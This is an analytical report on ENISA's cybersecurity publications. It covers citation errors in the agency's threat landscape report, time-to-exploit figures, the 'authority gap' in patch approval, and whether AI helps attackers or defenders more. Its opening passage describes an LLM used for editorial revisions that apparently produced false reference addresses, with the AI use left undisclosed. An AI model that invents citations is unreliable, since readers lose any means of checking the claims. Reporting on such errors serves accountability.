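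ENISA acknowledged "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It told Der Spiegel that there had been "human errors" and that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". That account could be true even if an LLM produced the false addresses. An LLM that revises a passage regenerates the text, including any links, and can alter an address that was correct in the draft. Some of the broken links may therefore have originally pointed to real sources. ENISA had not disclosed the use of AI in either report, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. Dietrich was most bothered that a public authority whose task is to issue reliable, traceable reports had failed to do so. He added that one click would have been enough to prevent the failure.

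Other governments have had similar problems with citations. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* mentions a US health report that cited studies that did not exist, and a draft AI policy that South Africa withdrew after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. ENISA kept its report online and corrected some of the links. The revised edition's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, which both consist of the words "References edited" and don't identify the references or mention AI.

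This makes it hard to tell whether any of the faulty footnotes supported a claim about AI. The one heise online describes did not. If the 26 errors were spread at random over the report, the AI subsection's 34 footnotes would contain about two on average, with a roughly 85% chance of at least one. But the errors probably cluster where someone used the AI tool, so the subsection could have had none or several.

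The 80% claim itself was not made up by AI. KnowBe4's report exists, and its figure and dates match ENISA's sentence. Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* quoted that sentence in October 2025, before the revisions, and the wording is the same in the current version.

A sentence can be true even if the link in its footnote is broken. The Russian group exists, for example, and Microsoft has written about it. But if the cited page never existed, the footnote gives readers no more reason to believe the sentence. It would also mean that nobody opened the link before publication, which is a reason to check the report's other footnotes. Even a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as with the AkiraBot article that ENISA cites for impersonation fraud.

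In the 2026 edition, ENISA added a disclaimer to its statement on AI use, saying that all references were accessible when it published the report. Checking accessibility should catch invented addresses, but it would not have caught that a figure about KnowBe4's emails had become a figure about social engineering worldwide. Noticing that required comparing the summary with the source.

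## How ENISA weighs attackers' use of AI against defenders'

ENISA designed the ETL as a catalogue of threats, so it can show little of how defenders use AI. When an AI filter stops an attack, or a company's own AI tool finds a flaw before attackers do, there is usually no harm and so no incident to count. The dataset will therefore contain more of AI's successes in attack than in defence, however carefully ENISA compiles it.

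ENISA's reports cover defence mainly as advice. Security Affairs' summary of the 2025 edition highlights promptly installing updates that fix known flaws and practising basic "cyber hygiene", neither of which requires AI.

ENISA compares attackers' and defenders' use of AI more directly in other publications from 2026. The fullest comparison is in *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (ENISA, 2026), released on 7 July. Frontier AI means the most advanced models. ENISA wrote the paper for national authorities, policymakers, defenders and service providers, after talking to national incident response teams, companies, open-source developers and academics. The agency acknowledges that AI could improve security but says that it is concentrating on immediate and mid-term challenges. The paper therefore consists mainly of warnings and recommendations, and does not give both sides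 equal attention.

### The argument of the July paper

ENISA expects AI to make each additional software flaw easier to find, so that people report flaws faster than many organisations can fix them. It also quotes CERT-EU as saying that the newest AI models can combine several flaws into one working attack. A company can therefore no longer be sure that the low-risk flaws it used to ignore are harmless.

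Attackers also need less time to exploit the flaws they find. Time-to-exploit is the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks, and it is negative if the attacks come before the fix. ENISA writes that the window between discovery and exploitation has shrunk from years to months, and now potentially to hours or minutes. Even before LLMs, attackers could compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. That used to take an expert some time, which gave everyone else a chance to install the patch. ENISA cites a warning about Anthropic's Mythos model from the Dutch cybersecurity centre, which concludes that defenders also lose the advantage of discovering a flaw privately.

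Organisations still take much longer than a few minutes to install a patch. They first test it, schedule a service interruption, and seek permission from a change advisory board, which approves changes to IT systems. ENISA uses the term "authority gap" for the board's inability to approve a countermeasure in the few minutes available. On this view, the main delay is procedural rather than technical.

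Attackers gain an advantage if they automate and defenders don't, so ENISA wants defenders to detect and respond to intrusions in under ten minutes. It adds that providers of critical services may have to let their systems install patches without prior approval.

### The authority gap in a worked example

According to ENISA, attackers can weaponize a newly disclosed flaw within 15 minutes, and the median time from getting in to taking data out is 72 minutes. The table applies both figures to a hypothetical attack. The times for the company that relies on approvals are invented. The automated company takes nine minutes to detect the intrusion and another nine to respond, the slowest performance that meets ENISA's target.

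| Time | Attacker | Company that relies on approvals | Company with automated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Learns of the flaw when the software maker discloses it | Puts the patch in a queue for testing | Puts the patch in a queue for testing |
| 9:15 | Gets in | Notices nothing | Notices nothing |
| 9:24 | Explores the network | An analyst sees an alert | Software detects the intrusion |
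| 9:33 | Explores the network, unless disconnected | The analyst asks to disconnect the server | Software disconnects the server |
| 10:27 | Takes the data, unless disconnected | The analyst is still waiting for an answer | The attacker has been out for 54 minutes |
| 14:00 | Has finished or given up | The board approves the patch | The board approves the patch |

Neither company patches in time. To keep the attacker out, they would have had to install the patch within 15 minutes of disclosure, with almost no time to test it. They had 87 minutes to prevent the theft, which is far more manageable. The first company's analyst saw the alert an hour before the data left and lacked only permission to act. Management could have given that permission months earlier, with a rule that whoever is on duty may disconnect a server. Such a rule would close much of the authority gap without any AI.

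If time-to-exploit is negative, attackers exploit the flaw before there is a patch for the board to approve, so a faster decision would not help. The defender then depends on limiting how far an intruder can get, which fits ENISA's existing advice to treat every environment as potentially compromised.

### Where the 15 and 72 minutes come from

ENISA attributes the two figures to "industry research", but its footnote cites a story on SecurityBrief, a trade-news site, rather than the original study. The paper doesn't name the company that did the research or describe the attacks it studied. In the terms used for the ETL, the two figures are repeated findings.

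Without more detail, "weaponise" could mean that attackers have a working break-in after 15 minutes, or only that they have begun to scan the internet for vulnerable machines. Scanning is much easier to automate, and the 72 minutes wouldn't be counted from a scan. Fifteen minutes is also what attackers can achieve, while 72 minutes is a median, so about half of the intrusions took at least that long. Their sum, 87 minutes, is therefore the length of a fast attack rather than a typical one.

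Comparisons over time have the same problem. According to Security Affairs, the 2025 edition described attackers as often exploiting new flaws within days. That describes common practice, whereas the 15-minute figure describes what the fastest attackers can do, so comparing them doesn't show that the time fell from days to 15 minutes in less than a year.

The paper's other evidence on speed is of similar quality. ENISA cites a blog post by the company Suzu Labs for negative time-to-exploit, and a website called Zero Day Clock for the claim that the gap between discovery and weaponisation is approaching zero. It cites a blog post by another company, AISLE, for the forecast that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may catch up with frontier models within 9 to 12 months. ENISA also quotes judgements and advice from Dutch, Belgian and Irish authorities, but no measurements.

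The argument would still hold with larger numbers, though. A company that patches once a month is exposed whether attackers take 15 minutes or two days. Attackers were also exploiting software flaws successfully before the frontier models of 2026, including in most of CERT-EU's significant incidents of 2025. The exact figures matter more for choosing a remedy. An organisation with two days to patch could speed up its approval process, whereas one with 15 minutes would have to do without it.

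### What happens when defenders use AI to find flaws

The paper includes figures from a defender. An industry representative told ENISA that one organisation had about 80 flaws with a CVE identifier (the standard catalogue number for a publicly known flaw) in the first quarter of 2025, and close to 500 in a quarter a year later. When the organisation started using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 per day, which would be about 45,000 per quarter.

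ENISA doesn't name the organisation, and it's unclear whether all of the 500 a day received identifiers or some were only candidates. It's also unclear how long the rate lasted. The number should fall after a first scan of old code, which can turn up flaws that have accumulated over decades. One organisation's experience can't show how common this is.

ENISA presents the case as a problem of volume, but it is also a success for defensive AI, since the organisation can fix flaws that attackers might otherwise have found. Whether it ends up safer depends on how many flaws it can fix per day and how many of the rest attackers find independently, neither of which the example covers. If it fixes 50 of the 500 flaws found each day, the backlog grows by 450 a day, but those 450 flaws existed before the tools found them. The danger increases if the list leaks, if the organisation discloses flaws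 before it can fix them, or if attackers run similar tools on the same code. Attackers probably will, at least on open-source software, which anyone can read.

The pressure has been greatest on open-source projects because volunteers often maintain them. By early 2026, AI-generated reports of flaws were overwhelming some maintainers. Many reports were repetitive, superficial or poorly checked, and people had to read them to find the valid ones. ENISA writes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shut down their programme for receiving flaw reports in January 2026. The platform HackerOne paused new submissions to a scheme that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software.

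Companies have since told ENISA that AI-generated vulnerability reports improved considerably within a few months. Maintainers therefore have fewer bad reports to sort through but more real flaws to repair. AI can also write patches, but someone has to check that they don't introduce new flaws. ENISA thinks the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to sorting, checking and repairing them.

Small firms are at a disadvantage because they have fewer security staff, and small manufacturers may be unable to afford the tests that new models make possible. ENISA suggests giving them guidance and access to the latest models, and expects some small organisations to move to cloud services, where a larger provider does more of the patching. If open-weight models catch up within a year, access will be less of an obstacle for both small firms and attackers, but small firms will still need staff to judge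 the models' findings.

Some weaknesses in defence don't call for better AI. ENISA cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75% of breaches, the victims had logs that should have revealed unusual behaviour. The signals were scattered across different tools, and nobody acted on them. Connecting such signals is one of the more convincing uses for defensive AI, but an organisation that ignores its current alerts could also ignore those from a new system.

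### The price of automatic patching

ENISA describes the decision to patch automatically as weighing the risk that an update breaks a system against the "near-certainty" of an AI-driven breach. The paper offers no evidence that a breach is nearly certain for any particular organisation, but automatic patching can be justified even if a breach is less likely than that. Suppose waiting for approval raises the probability of a breach by *p*, and skipping tests raises the probability that an update breaks something by *q*. If a breach costs *B* and an outage costs *D*, automatic patching saves money on average when *pB* is greater than *qD*.

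Suppose a breach costs €2 million and 2% of untested updates cause an outage. For an office system whose failure costs €100,000, the expected cost of an untested update is €2,000, so automation is worthwhile once waiting adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a breach. For a hospital system whose failure costs €5 million, the threshold is 5 percentage points. Some organisations should therefore automate even if ENISA greatly overestimates the danger, while others should be reluctant even if attackers are very fast. ENISA allows for this when it writes that critical systems may need other protection until a patch is in place.

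Automating updates can also worsen another danger described in the same paper. ENISA warns that attackers increasingly get in through the software supply chain, for instance by hiding malicious code in a trusted update. An organisation that installs every update within minutes would install a malicious one just as quickly, while a short delay would give others time to notice it. ENISA discusses both dangers but doesn't explain how an organisation should balance them.

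ENISA also hasn't settled the role of people. It considers organisational approval too slow, yet recommends "human-gated" workflows and wants human review to stay "firmly in the loop". These positions are compatible if software takes reversible steps, such as disconnecting a server, and people decide on the rest. The paper doesn't specify which steps to leave to software, which is probably what most organisations would find hardest to decide.

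### The case that defenders gain more

The European Commission published a more optimistic account on the same day as ENISA's paper. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the benefits of frontier models for preparedness, detection and response, and describes the opportunities as "unprecedented". The Commission's *Factsheet* gives the plan's purpose as both addressing the risks and using the opportunities.

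Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software maker has its own source code and design documents, and can run an AI tool on a product before anyone else sees it. Organisations know how they have configured their systems and can feed their logs to a model. ENISA proposes that European authorities and operators pool incident reports, malware samples and other data, with safeguards, to train defensive systems. But attackers need only one way in and lose little when an attempt fails, whereas a defender's failed patch can halt operations at a hospital or factory.

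ENISA itself expects frontier AI to help developers secure their code "in the long run". Customers don't have to patch flaws that developers remove before release. The immediate problem is older software, including open-source components and products whose makers no longer support them. ENISA and the Commission therefore disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests. Attackers may gain first, because they can use a flaw as soon as they find it, and defenders may gain later, as safer software replaces the old. The damage in the meantime depends on how long the replacement takes, which ENISA doesn't estimate.

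The agency's 2026 NIS360 report, which compares how well prepared critical sectors are, seems to contain its plainest verdict on whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. According to the website CyberMaterial, ENISA found that AI was making attacks more accessible and effective faster than it was helping defenders. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* is more even, reporting that AI can improve detection and response but can also make social engineering more convincing and shorten the time to exploitation. Neither summary gives measurements of how fast AI is helping each side, so the verdict is best read as an expert assessment.

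### The November assessment

ENISA returned to the question on 10 November 2026 in its *2026 Report on the State of Cybersecurity in the Union*, which it publishes every two years. It rated the threat level "substantial". EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that this means attackers may target organisations directly or reach them through recently discovered flaws, and that serious disruption of important services and EU bodies is a realistic possibility.

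Member states scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's cybersecurity index, and most reached a mature or advanced level. The index covers their maturity, capabilities and resources, but it doesn't measure the share of attacks they can stop or how many defenders use AI. *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives a lower average, 66.72, for putting policy into practice. Averages conceal differences between countries. In *ENISA*, an article for the news site Eunews, Magenta (2026) stresses that member states still differ in how well they prepare for and respond to incidents.

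Anadolu Ajansı reports that ENISA called AI a multiplier of both offensive and defensive capacity, which doesn't show which side gains more. More specifically, ENISA says that advances in AI models speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Defenders also benefit from faster discovery, but they gain nothing from faster exploitation. The Euronews headline covers only attacks, although its one-line summary mentions opportunities for "both better defence and attack".

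The proposed remedies are mostly institutional. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) lists enforcing existing laws, preparing for emergencies, protecting critical infrastructure, making supply chains safer, improving education, and sharing intelligence better. None is specific to AI. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, cited frontier models and a series of incidents in refrigeration systems as reasons for sharing information in good time. Such sharing can't stop the attack in the worked example, which is over in 87 minutes, but it can warn the next victims.

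### How defenders' uptake changes the statistics

The July paper gives no figures for how many defenders use AI or for which tasks. ENISA recommends that authorities use AI to hunt for intruders and that organisations install AI-based detection on all their machines, but it doesn't say how many already do. This makes it hard to judge how far defenders lag behind attackers, or whether those who use such tools suffer less harm.

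Greater uptake would also affect ENISA's incident counts, lowering them through better prevention and raising them through better detection of attacks that would previously have gone unnoticed. Counts also depend on what analysts examine. CERT-EU's report on 2025 included its first dedicated analysis of attacks on partner organisations, which recorded 178 cases against 90 partners. There was no equivalent analysis for the year before, so nobody can tell whether such attacks had become more common.

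ENISA's own use of AI for the 2026 edition could have a similar effect, but its disclaimer doesn't state whether the tools found incidents that staff would have missed. Counting the incidents found only with AI would show how much of any rise came from better detection. To measure AI's effect on defence, ENISA would have to compare losses at similar organisations with and without AI tools.
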